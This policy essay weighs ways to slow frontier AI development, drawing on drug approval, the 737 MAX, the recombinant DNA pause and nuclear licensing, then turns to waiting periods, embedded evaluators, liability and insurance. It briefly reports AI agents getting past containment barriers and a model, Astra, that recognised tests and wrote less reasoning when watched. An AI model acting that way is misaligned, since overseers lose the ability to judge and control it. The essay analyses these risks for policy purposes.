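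Drug companies also trade a right to faster review, which puts a price on delay. The FDA gives some developers of treatments for rare childhood diseases a "priority review voucher", which they can sell, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Fierce Pharma's *Fortress sells FDA voucher for $205M after Zycubo approval last month* reports a $205 million sale in February 2026. The voucher cuts the target review time from ten months to about six, so the buyer paid roughly $51 million for each month cut. Another voucher sold for $180 million, or $45 million a month, according to Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*.

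These prices overstate the cost of delaying an ordinary drug because companies buy vouchers for their most promising products. But they are better evidence of the cost of delay than anything AI developers have published about their own delays, because companies actually paid them. A voucher gets a company an earlier decision without lowering the standard of proof, so the drug may still be rejected.

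### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can have the power to block a product and still fail to use it. In the United States, an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. But the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do part of the checking for it. These employees know the aircraft well, but the company whose work they check pays their salaries.

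Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. The FAA certified it in March 2017. The plane included software called MCAS that could automatically push its nose down, and a single faulty sensor could trigger the software by mistake. Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA sent airlines an emergency safety directive but let the aircraft keep flying. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed another 157 people. China and the European Union then grounded the aircraft, and the United States soon followed.

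In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the plane's accidents on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The staff also listed production pressure and "conflicted representation" among the main causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that they found Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

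The Boeing 737 MAX was still grounded when the US House report on its certification appeared, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding began. Boeing lost billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

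With hindsight, Boeing would have done better to delay the aircraft and correct the software. But its managers had to compare lost orders with a disaster they may have thought very unlikely. Suppose a delay would have cost $1 billion and a crash followed by a grounding would have cost $20 billion. On financial grounds alone, they would have waited only if they believed this would reduce the chance of that outcome by more than five percentage points. The threat of a long grounding makes a company careful only if it recognises the danger.

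Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the rules needed to be fixed. A developer could likewise comply with California's AI law and still release an unsafe system, because the law lets developers write their own safety frameworks.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

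In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, one of the pioneers, was working with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such DNA got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is common in laboratories and lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off that part of his research.

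In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had recently put new genes into bacteria, so some of the field's leaders were asking themselves to wait too.

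Many scientists protested the pause, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended, though not unanimously, that the research continue under strict precautions.

In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research, issued guidelines that required better containment for riskier experiments. The lowest of four levels required ordinary laboratory practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. A group could go ahead as soon as it had the right equipment and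 bacteria, without waiting for every other group to be ready.

The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from researchers who broke these guidelines. That threat helps explain why researchers followed them, but it explains the original pause less well, because the pause began two years before the guidelines existed. The National Library of Medicine emphasises scientists' sense of professional duty and their experience working with NIH committees.

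They also gave up fairly little by pausing. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, and there were hardly any products to sell. A researcher who waited might have lost the chance to publish first, but not if everyone else waited too.

Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH could relax its rules because the guidelines allowed for changes. The pause may therefore have prevented no harm. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg said in 1977 that the pause had been right at the time, but that he didn't know whether he would do it again. That seems fair, since nobody could have known in 1974 how small the danger was.

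### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant's owner spends most of the money before selling any electricity, and usually borrows much of it. A licensing delay therefore adds interest to the plant's cost, and the amount depends on when the delay happens.

Suppose an owner has spent $6 billion of borrowed money on an almost finished plant and pays 8% interest. A one-year delay adds $480 million in interest, and a three-year delay adds about $1.56 billion because unpaid interest accrues interest too. If the same one-year delay happens during planning, when the owner has borrowed only $200 million, it adds $16 million. The owner loses a year of electricity sales in either case, but a regulator can spare the owner much of the interest by settling the difficult questions before construction begins.

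Safety regulation explains only part of the rise in nuclear costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes over half of the cost increase at American plants between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings, which are meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only some of that increase.

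The costs of regulation are hard to separate from those of poor management. If a safety rule changes during construction, workers may have to tear out and rebuild finished work. The owner then pays for extra labour, supervision and interest, but only part of that cost may look like the result of regulation.

### Comparing these cases with frontier AI

| | Medicines | Boeing 737 MAX | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2026 |
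|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could a regulator deny access to the market? | Yes, before any sale | Yes, before and after sale | No, but the NIH could withhold funding from 1976 | Yes, before a plant could operate | In the EU after release; in the US once, through export controls |
| Did the rule bind all rivals? | Yes, if they sold in the US | Certification did, but the grounding stopped only Boeing | Everyone complied voluntarily | All reactors, but not coal or gas plants | No, duties vary by place and company |
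| Was the harm visible? | Injuries often, useless treatment less so | Yes, after the crashes | No, it was hypothetical | Major accidents were | Sometimes |
| Were the tests mature? | Largely | Largely, but they missed a fatal flaw | No, so scientists relied on containment | For equipment more than for rare accidents | No |
| Could foreign competitors ignore the rule? | Only outside the US | Only where other regulators let them | Yes, but they complied | Yes, but few sold electricity to the same customers | Yes, outside the markets that regulate them |

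Drug companies accept long delays mainly because they have no other way to reach American patients. Patents also give them some protection from copying while they wait. AI developers have less protection, since a rival can build a similar model independently. An unapproved drug is of little use to its maker, but a developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A rule based on drug approval would therefore have to cover internal use to have a similar effect.

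Even a rule that covers a whole industry can leave out competitors for the same customers. Owners of nuclear plants had to wait for licences, while coal and gas plants faced different rules and could take their customers. A law that covered only the largest AI models could have a similar effect if smaller models became good enough to replace them. That might be acceptable if the smaller models were safer, but Governor Newsom doubted they would be when he vetoed SB 1047.

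The DNA pause began before anyone had been hurt, while the FAA kept the 737 MAX flying even after a crash, so visible harm is neither necessary for a delay nor enough to guarantee one. But the biologists worked in a small field with little money at stake, and their own leaders asked them to pause. AI developers have investors who expect a return and rivals who disagree about the danger. The NIH could stop the biologists' research by withdrawing grants, but no public agency can stop frontier AI research that way, because most of the developers' money comes from investors and customers.

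Immature tests make it harder to decide when a delay should end. In a drug trial, researchers can compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, and being in a trial doesn't change how the drug works. An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and a criminal may later find a use for it that no tester considered. The biologists also lacked good tests, so they contained their experiments, much as OpenAI now isolates its research models from the internet. But unlike weakened bacteria, AI agents can look for ways past the barriers around them, and in 2026 they repeatedly got through.

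Some mistakes are also easier to undo with AI than with aircraft. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could use another model the next day, whereas airlines had to park hundreds of aircraft. But if a developer has published a model's weights, mistakes are harder to undo than with aircraft, because nobody can recall every copy. Delaying an AI system also wastes less capital than delaying a nuclear plant, because the developer can use its chips for other work.

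Foreign competition is a more serious difference. After 1962, American drug companies increasingly introduced their discoveries in Britain first, according to Grabowski and his colleagues. Regulation moved some early sales abroad, but foreign companies still had to satisfy the FDA before they could sell to Americans. AI regulators can impose a similar condition on products sold in their own markets, but they can't stop a foreign developer from using its best models at home, where they could speed up its research or strengthen its country's armed forces. A government considering a delay to AI therefore has to weigh a strategic loss that it could ignore when it delayed a new medicine.

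## Would a legal waiting period or a power to block models work?

In the United States, a company needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine or a new type of airliner. In November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to give the government a similar power over frontier AI. He wants the power to cover internal use as well as release, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build a stronger one.

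### Amodei's five principles

Amodei describes his proposal as an early outline of a possible law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to frontier companies. It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations with a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
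3. Every company would admit embedded evaluators, who would work somewhat like bank supervisors.
4. For 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. An agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no values.

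Only the blocking powers could stop a release. Under the waiting period, a company could sell its new model from the first day, as long as its researchers kept using the previous one to work on the next generation.

Amodei had asked for less five months earlier, in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or reverse deployment, but did not mention training runs. It limited this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

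Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a much stricter bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Neither their ban nor Amodei's outline was law in early December. Amodei also endorsed three existing bills, but Mowshowitz describes them as part of Amodei's answer to competition from China.

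### Other ways to slow developers down

In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that AI companies would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, a model would later have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

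During those 30 days, a company could still use the model to build its successor. Hassabis said the body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary", according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, but he did not say what would make one necessary.

The US government has sought a similar review, pushing developers to submit models for testing a month before release, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. No federal AI safety law requires developers to agree, though the suspension of Fable 5 gave them a reason to.

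AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written shortly after the July statement by AI company employees, considers three ways to limit development itself:

- **Limit computing power.** A company would use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, a tenth of the share that Gan assumed for a race at full speed.
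- **Limit which models can do research.** Developers could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. This is a waiting period three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's.
- **Limit the risk.** Outside assessors would examine each company's safety case, a documented argument that its systems are safe enough, and estimate the danger. The government might allow each company a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe.

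The last figure, 1% a month, is almost 14,000 times the rate of catastrophic failure the FAA allows, which is one in a billion per hour of flight. The AI Futures Project derived its figure from an example in which an unrestricted transition to very powerful AI has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover. It supposed that the United States, acting alone, could reduce this to about 40% without falling behind China.

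| Rule | What an inspector must find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing power | How the company uses its chips | Treats careful and careless companies alike |
| Waiting period | Which models help with research, and when their training ended | Safety work and capability work overlap |
| Threshold with a safety case | Whether the system is safe enough | Relies on uncertain judgements |
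| Review before release | How the model performs in tests | Leaves internal use alone |

In principle, the AI Futures Project prefers a limit based on risk over a constant limit on computing power. A constant limit would cause most of its delay early, while models are still fairly weak. A limit based on risk would slow companies most when the danger was greatest, and would reward them for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

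In practice, the project is less confident that anyone can measure the risk. Lifland (2026), writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says limits on computing power are more promising for now than Amodei's preferred approach, capability thresholds tied to safety improvements. Lifland's position seems stronger while risk estimates are so poor, because an inspector can count chips without knowing how dangerous a model is.

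The AI Futures Project also claims that the government could order companies to slow down today with little preparation. A reader disputes this in a comment on the project's blog, arguing that no existing statute mentions limits on training or computing power for research. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry, but Congress designed it to increase production, and a court might not accept an order to produce less.

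The same commenter estimates that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, including one or two years for an agency to write the rule. Another commenter replies that Congress can pass emergency bills within days. Congress could also save time by writing the waiting period into the law instead of having an agency set its length.

### How much time would a waiting period gain?

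Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how long several measures would delay two milestones: AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The model simulates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Because nobody knows how strong this effect is, the model gives a wide range of possible delays, and Lifland reports the median.

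| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities much less in this model, by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

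The six-week delay has such a small effect because it stops only one stage of work, and only once. Anthropic's researchers can still use existing models to find better training methods, then apply them to the postponed run. Lifland estimates that the 42-day pause would delay dangerous capabilities by only about 6% of that time.

Amodei, by contrast, expects other work to recover some but not most of the lost time. The two claims may be compatible, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's own schedule, while Lifland estimates when AI will reach a much more advanced stage. Research can make up more of the lost time before AI reaches that stage.

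A waiting period applies to every new model and each time weakens the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose each new generation of AI would take 12 months of research without AI help. The first generation makes researchers twice as fast, the second four times as fast and the third eight times as fast.

| Time needed to build | Without a waiting period | With a two-month waiting period |
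|---|---|---|
| Second generation | 6 months | 7 months |
| Third generation | 3 months | 4 months |
| Fourth generation | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Total | 10.5 months | 13.5 months |

To build the second generation under the rule, researchers first work for two months without AI help. The remaining ten months of work then takes five months with the first generation's help. The two-month wait delays them by only one month because they keep working during it. But each generation adds another month of delay, which matters much more when the next model would otherwise take only six weeks.

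The waiting period delays research very little if AI does not speed it up much. If each generation made researchers only 10% faster than the one before, a two-month wait would set them back less than six days. The AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt AI can rapidly improve itself will accept such a rule, since they should expect only a small delay.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI progress is accelerating. IFP, a think tank, notes that as of August 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. IFP adds that even fully automating research might only keep progress at its current rate. METR's later review of Anthropic found a large acceleration, partly because it included models that the company had not released.

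Lifland's estimates probably overstate the effect of Amodei's rule. They assume the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make ten small improvements and use each one in research immediately, unless the law counted them together.

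The estimates also measure time, not safety. Two extra months help only if people use them to make AI safer, and Lifland believes making the risk very low would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause and thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

### What could an embedded evaluator check?

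To enforce a waiting period, an evaluator would need to know when a model finished training and which research tasks it then performed. The company's computer records should contain much of this information. The evaluator could compare those records with what staff said they were doing, and could use an AI model to search far more records than a person could read.

Even the end of training is hard to define, as another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog points out. Developers often continue to train a model after they start using it. If every update restarted the waiting period, a model updated monthly would never become available for research. If updates didn't restart it, a developer could finish a weak version early and improve it during the waiting period. The law could restart the period only when an update raised the model's capabilities by a set amount, but someone would have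 to measure the increase.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what an evaluator can learn from inside a company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding data on internal models raises the estimated speed of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might limit further acceleration. A law could let companies remove trade secrets from the public report while requiring the evaluator to give the regulator the full version.

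METR also had access because Anthropic allowed it. A company could let an evaluator in while the findings were harmless and withdraw access when they might delay a model. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and Amodei's proposal would give AI evaluators a similar right.

A developer could get around a limit on computing power by paying another company to run its model and create training data, then buying the data back. The computing would look like service to a customer, although its purpose was to build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Evaluators would have to check compliance with both bans.

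The exemption for safety work may be the easiest part of a waiting period to abuse. Suppose a team uses a new model to develop software that finds errors in another model's reasoning. The software helps people supervise AI, but the company can also use it to train a model that makes fewer errors. Even an evaluator who knows exactly what the team did may be unable to say whether the law allowed it.

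The AI Futures Project suggests combining its limit on computing power with a requirement that companies publish their safety research, including most of the code. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would then be paying for work that its rivals could use for free. But a company may keep its best methods out of experiments it has to publish, which would make those experiments less informative about its real models. The project would start by requiring companies to use only 5% of their computing power for published safety research and raise the share if the system worked.

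Lawmakers could also drop the exemption. That would make a waiting period much easier to enforce, but safety researchers would have to study the new model without its help, so they would lose some of the benefit of the extra time.

### Who decides when the evidence is unclear?

Tests often fail to show whether a model is safe. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. When researchers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers warned OpenAI that they could not judge Astra's safety, but the company released it anyway.

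A power to block models might not have changed this outcome if the government had to prove that Astra was dangerous, because it probably could not have done so. OpenAI could not have proved that Astra was safe either, so the model would have stayed off the market if the burden of proof had been on OpenAI. Amodei's second principle lets the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, which seems to require the government to prove the danger. His fifth principle requires more of the developer, because a model above a threshold could proceed only if safety had improved enough.

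People can also disagree about whether a company has reached a threshold. After METR published its review of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed that threshold. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency would set the thresholds, and a licensed tester or embedded evaluator could supply the evidence.

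The law must also say what happens if officials miss the deadline. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA did not act in time. Congress then reversed that rule and required approval before sale. An AI regulator with too few staff would approve dangerous models by default under the old rule and delay safe ones under the new rule. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is less than half a day of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, so money should not be the main obstacle to competent testing.

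### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Regulation can give large companies an advantage if every company pays roughly the same amount to comply. Suppose tests, audits and embedded evaluators cost $50 million a year. That would be about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $53 billion in sales and 10% for one with $500 million. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking this kind of advantage through regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that companies with "armies of lawyers" will write the rules, Freedom Bunker reports.

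Amodei and Hassabis would both exempt smaller developers. That protects most start-ups, but not a small company about to build its first frontier model. The government could pay for that company's tests or charge fees in proportion to revenue.

A waiting period protects large companies from competition less than an expensive audit does. It is hardest on the developer with the most capable model, because that developer must do its research with an older model in the meantime. A rival whose new model is no better than those already in use might not have to wait. If Anthropic is ahead when such a law takes effect, the law would probably help its competitors catch up.

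Alex Tabarrok answers the charge of regulatory capture by arguing that wary voters can follow the debate in public. This is a good answer while Congress is debating a law, but a weaker one once an agency starts writing technical rules that few voters will read, especially if the agency gets its money and most of its information from the companies it supervises. Hassabis's independent board would help only if its members could get technical advice from people with no stake in those companies.

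### Could officials misuse the power?

Le Pogam also objects, not quite fairly, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei asks for a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and in his June essay he calls for protection against political favouritism. But he doesn't explain how either would work, and the suspension of Fable 5 shows why the details matter. The Commerce Department removed the model from the market with a private letter and never published its evidence.

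Some critics of Hassabis's plan think it would leave the government with the same power over AI companies and only make that power easier to use, according to TechCentral. A law could limit that power by requiring officials to publish their reasons, decide by a deadline and defend any decision to block a model in court. Some evidence of danger would have to stay secret, but a judge could still see it.

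Rules that apply automatically are harder to misuse. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power would apply equally to every frontier company, so a government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked. Officials might take a bribe to ignore a violation, but that would be easier to detect than a biased safety assessment. A fixed waiting period has the same advantage. But Amodei would let an agency extend the period, and officials could abuse that power unless each extension applied to every developer.

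Officials can make honest mistakes too. They may block a harmless model because they misunderstand a test, or approve a dangerous one because the company hid a problem from them, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Lifland expects the judgements to be disputed whoever makes them, but would still rather have the government decide than let companies weigh their own profits against other people's safety.

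### When is a delay worth the benefits it postpones?

IFP warns that slower AI development could postpone economic growth and cures for diseases. People can still use the new model during a waiting period, but if the government blocks its release, they lose whatever it does better than existing models. IFP proposes reducing these losses by moving chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work and customer services, so that existing AI spreads faster while frontier development slows.

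The economist Charles Jones gives a simple rule for comparing growth with the danger of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). Society should continue to develop AI as long as

***g* > δ × *v*,**

where *g* is the annual growth in consumption from AI and δ is the annual risk of extinction. The value of a year of life, *v*, is measured in years of average consumption, and Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk, society should continue, because 10% is more than 6%. If the risk is 2%, it should stop.

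As people become richer, *v* rises, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. The result depends heavily on how quickly *v* rises. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, one common assumption implies that society should continue for 40 years and accept a total risk of about 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

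The AI Futures Project's example limit of a 1% risk per company per month would be far too dangerous under Jones's rule if growth were the only benefit. Three companies at that limit would create a risk of about 36% a year, so growth would have to exceed 200% a year to justify it. But Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because they would then be weighing one risk of death against another.

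Bostrom's calculation concerns exactly that exchange, with an average of 40 years of life left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If people have the same chance of dying each year, about one in 40 will die during a year's delay and lose the chance of a much longer life. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, another year's delay is worthwhile when

**the fall in *x* during that year > (1 − *x*)/40 − 1/1,400.**

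The last term counts the year that people live while they wait. If *x* is 20%, a one-year delay must reduce *x* by about 1.9 percentage points, a five-month delay by about 0.8 points, and a two-month delay by about 0.3 points.

On these figures, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is worthwhile if it improves safety even modestly, but a pause of many years is worthwhile only if safety improves steadily throughout. The required improvement would be even smaller if Bostrom counted future generations, because a delay of a few months would barely affect them compared with extinction, which would prevent them from existing.

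## Can liability and insurance make early release cost more than delay?

Officials who enforce a waiting period or block a model have to judge how dangerous the model is before it has hurt anyone. Under liability, the developer makes that judgement and pays for any harm afterwards. Liability can also cover a developer's internal use of a model, which most AI laws leave out, because a company can sue if a developer's unreleased model breaks into its systems.

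### Three rules for who pays

Under negligence, a developer pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. He wants them to treat frontier AI in much the same way. Under product liability, the maker pays if a defect in its product caused the harm. In cases about a product's design, American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonable, so the maker's care can still matter.

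The hypothetical firm from the beginning could spend $3 billion on a delay that would cut the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 5% to 1%. Suppose now that court awards are its only possible loss and that it can pay them in full.

| Rule | Expected damages if it releases now | Expected damages if it waits | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
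| Negligence, if the court thinks it should have waited | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Negligence, if the court thinks early release was reasonable | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Strict liability makes the delay worthwhile, and so does negligence if the court sets a high standard of care. But under negligence, if no rival waited either, the firm can argue that it followed normal practice, and a jury may agree. The Institute for Law & AI argues in a blog post that liability can encourage the best precautions instead of just reasonable ones, which is true of strict liability but much less true of negligence.

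Strict liability can also cause too much delay, because waiting costs the firm $3 billion but society $4 billion. If waiting prevented $3.5 billion of expected harm, the firm would wait even though society would be better off with the release.

Victims must also prove that the model caused their harm. If they could prove this in only one case in three, waiting would save the firm only about $2.7 billion under strict liability, so it would release early. Causation is hardest to prove when a person misuses a model, because the developer can blame that person. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI told a Florida court that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning, and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

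In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence but making it easier to prove. Courts would borrow product liability's "malfunction doctrine", which lets them infer a fault from the way a product failed. This would help victims who can't find out what went wrong inside a neural network.

### When the firm can't pay

Suppose the firm has only $50 billion and cannot pay the other $150 billion of the damage, which makes it judgment-proof for that amount. Under strict liability, waiting reduces its expected payment from $2.5 billion to $0.5 billion. The $2 billion saving is less than the $3 billion cost of the delay, so the firm releases the model without waiting.

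If a court would require the delay, the firm would need only $60 billion under a negligence rule, instead of $75 billion, because a firm that waited would owe nothing.

Liability therefore has the least influence on developers with the least money. Anthropic's cash reserves and share sale proceeds came to more than $200 billion, so it has a great deal to lose. A start-up with $2 billion would save only $80 million in expected damages by delaying as long.

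Compulsory insurance could solve much of this problem. Suppose the law required the firm with $50 billion to buy another $100 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium would be $5 billion for an immediate release and $1 billion after a delay. Waiting would save the firm $4 billion in premiums and $2 billion in expected losses from its own assets, for a total of $6 billion, twice what the delay costs.

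Insurance would also help with overconfident developers. A firm that wrongly thinks its model is safe will ignore the threat of a lawsuit, but it would still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the danger.

That estimate may be very poor, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of accidents on which car insurers base their prices. If the insurer could not tell whether the firm's safeguards worked and charged $3 billion either way, waiting would save only the $2 billion from the firm's own assets, and the firm would release early. Insurers could reduce this problem by demanding the kind of access embedded evaluators have. If they still refused cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on release.

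### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Neither damages nor ordinary insurance can compensate anyone for a disaster that kills most people or destroys the courts. Weil considers this the main gap in American law because he believes such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that courts add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, in smaller cases where the developer had also risked a catastrophe.

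Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage and leaves nobody able to sue. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $1 billion from the catastrophe. An ordinary award after the accident covers only the $100 million. To make the developer pay for the risk of catastrophe too, the court would have to add $100 billion, which is the $1 billion of expected harm divided by the 1% chance that the accident happens.

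This award would be 1,000 times the compensation. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* lists this limited access to punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main weaknesses in current law. Awards of the size he proposes would therefore require a major change in the law, not just judges who are more willing to grant them.

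The size of the award also depends on the estimated probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If one expert puts it at 0.01% and another at 0.001%, the award is either $100 billion or $10 billion, depending on which expert the jury believes. Juries already choose between experts, but rarely with so little evidence.

Few companies could pay $100 billion, so Weil combines the proposal with compulsory insurance. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of one of his talks describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so lawmakers would have to change that rule too.

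Developers might prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For example, a company could train a model never to leak customers' data while doing nothing about its ability to escape human control. Weil accepts this objection in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. In setting punitive damages, he would give heavy weight to how much preventing a kind of accident also reduces the risk of catastrophe. By that test, the attack on Hugging Face should lead to a much larger punitive award than bad tax advice from a chatbot, because stronger controls on AI agents might prevent both such attacks and a catastrophe.

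Courts are also slow. At an interest rate of 8%, an award would have to arrive about 13 years late before the $8 billion that waiting saves under strict liability was worth less than the $3 billion cost of delay. Lost interest is therefore a smaller problem than outdated verdicts. The AI policy organisation Fathom objects that the field will have changed so much by the time a case reaches court that developers will learn little from the verdict about what reasonable care requires by then. This objection is serious for negligence but weaker for strict liability, because a strictly liable developer doesn't need to know what a jury will consider reasonable.

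### The "suicide region"

A developer would suffer in a catastrophe too, so it might seem to have enough reason to be careful even without liability. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reason can disappear in a race. The model has two players that could deploy a very powerful AI. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the AI is aligned and worth *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. The payoffs are:

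**Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I***

**Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D***

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. The player therefore deploys as soon as *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

If *I* = 10, π = 80%, *D* = 100 and *S* = 0, a player in a race deploys once the AI is worth more than 12.5. If it is worth 20, the leader's expected payoff is −14 and the follower's is −20, so each player would rather lead than follow, although both would get zero if neither deployed. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which players deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off.

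| Situation, with the figures above | Deploys once *V* is above |
|---|---|
| Race with no liability | 12.5 |
| No race, one player counting only its own losses | 37.5 |
| One decision-maker counting both players' losses | 62.5 |
| Race with liability of 200 for the leader | 62.5 |
| Race in which the follower gets 40% | 62.5 |

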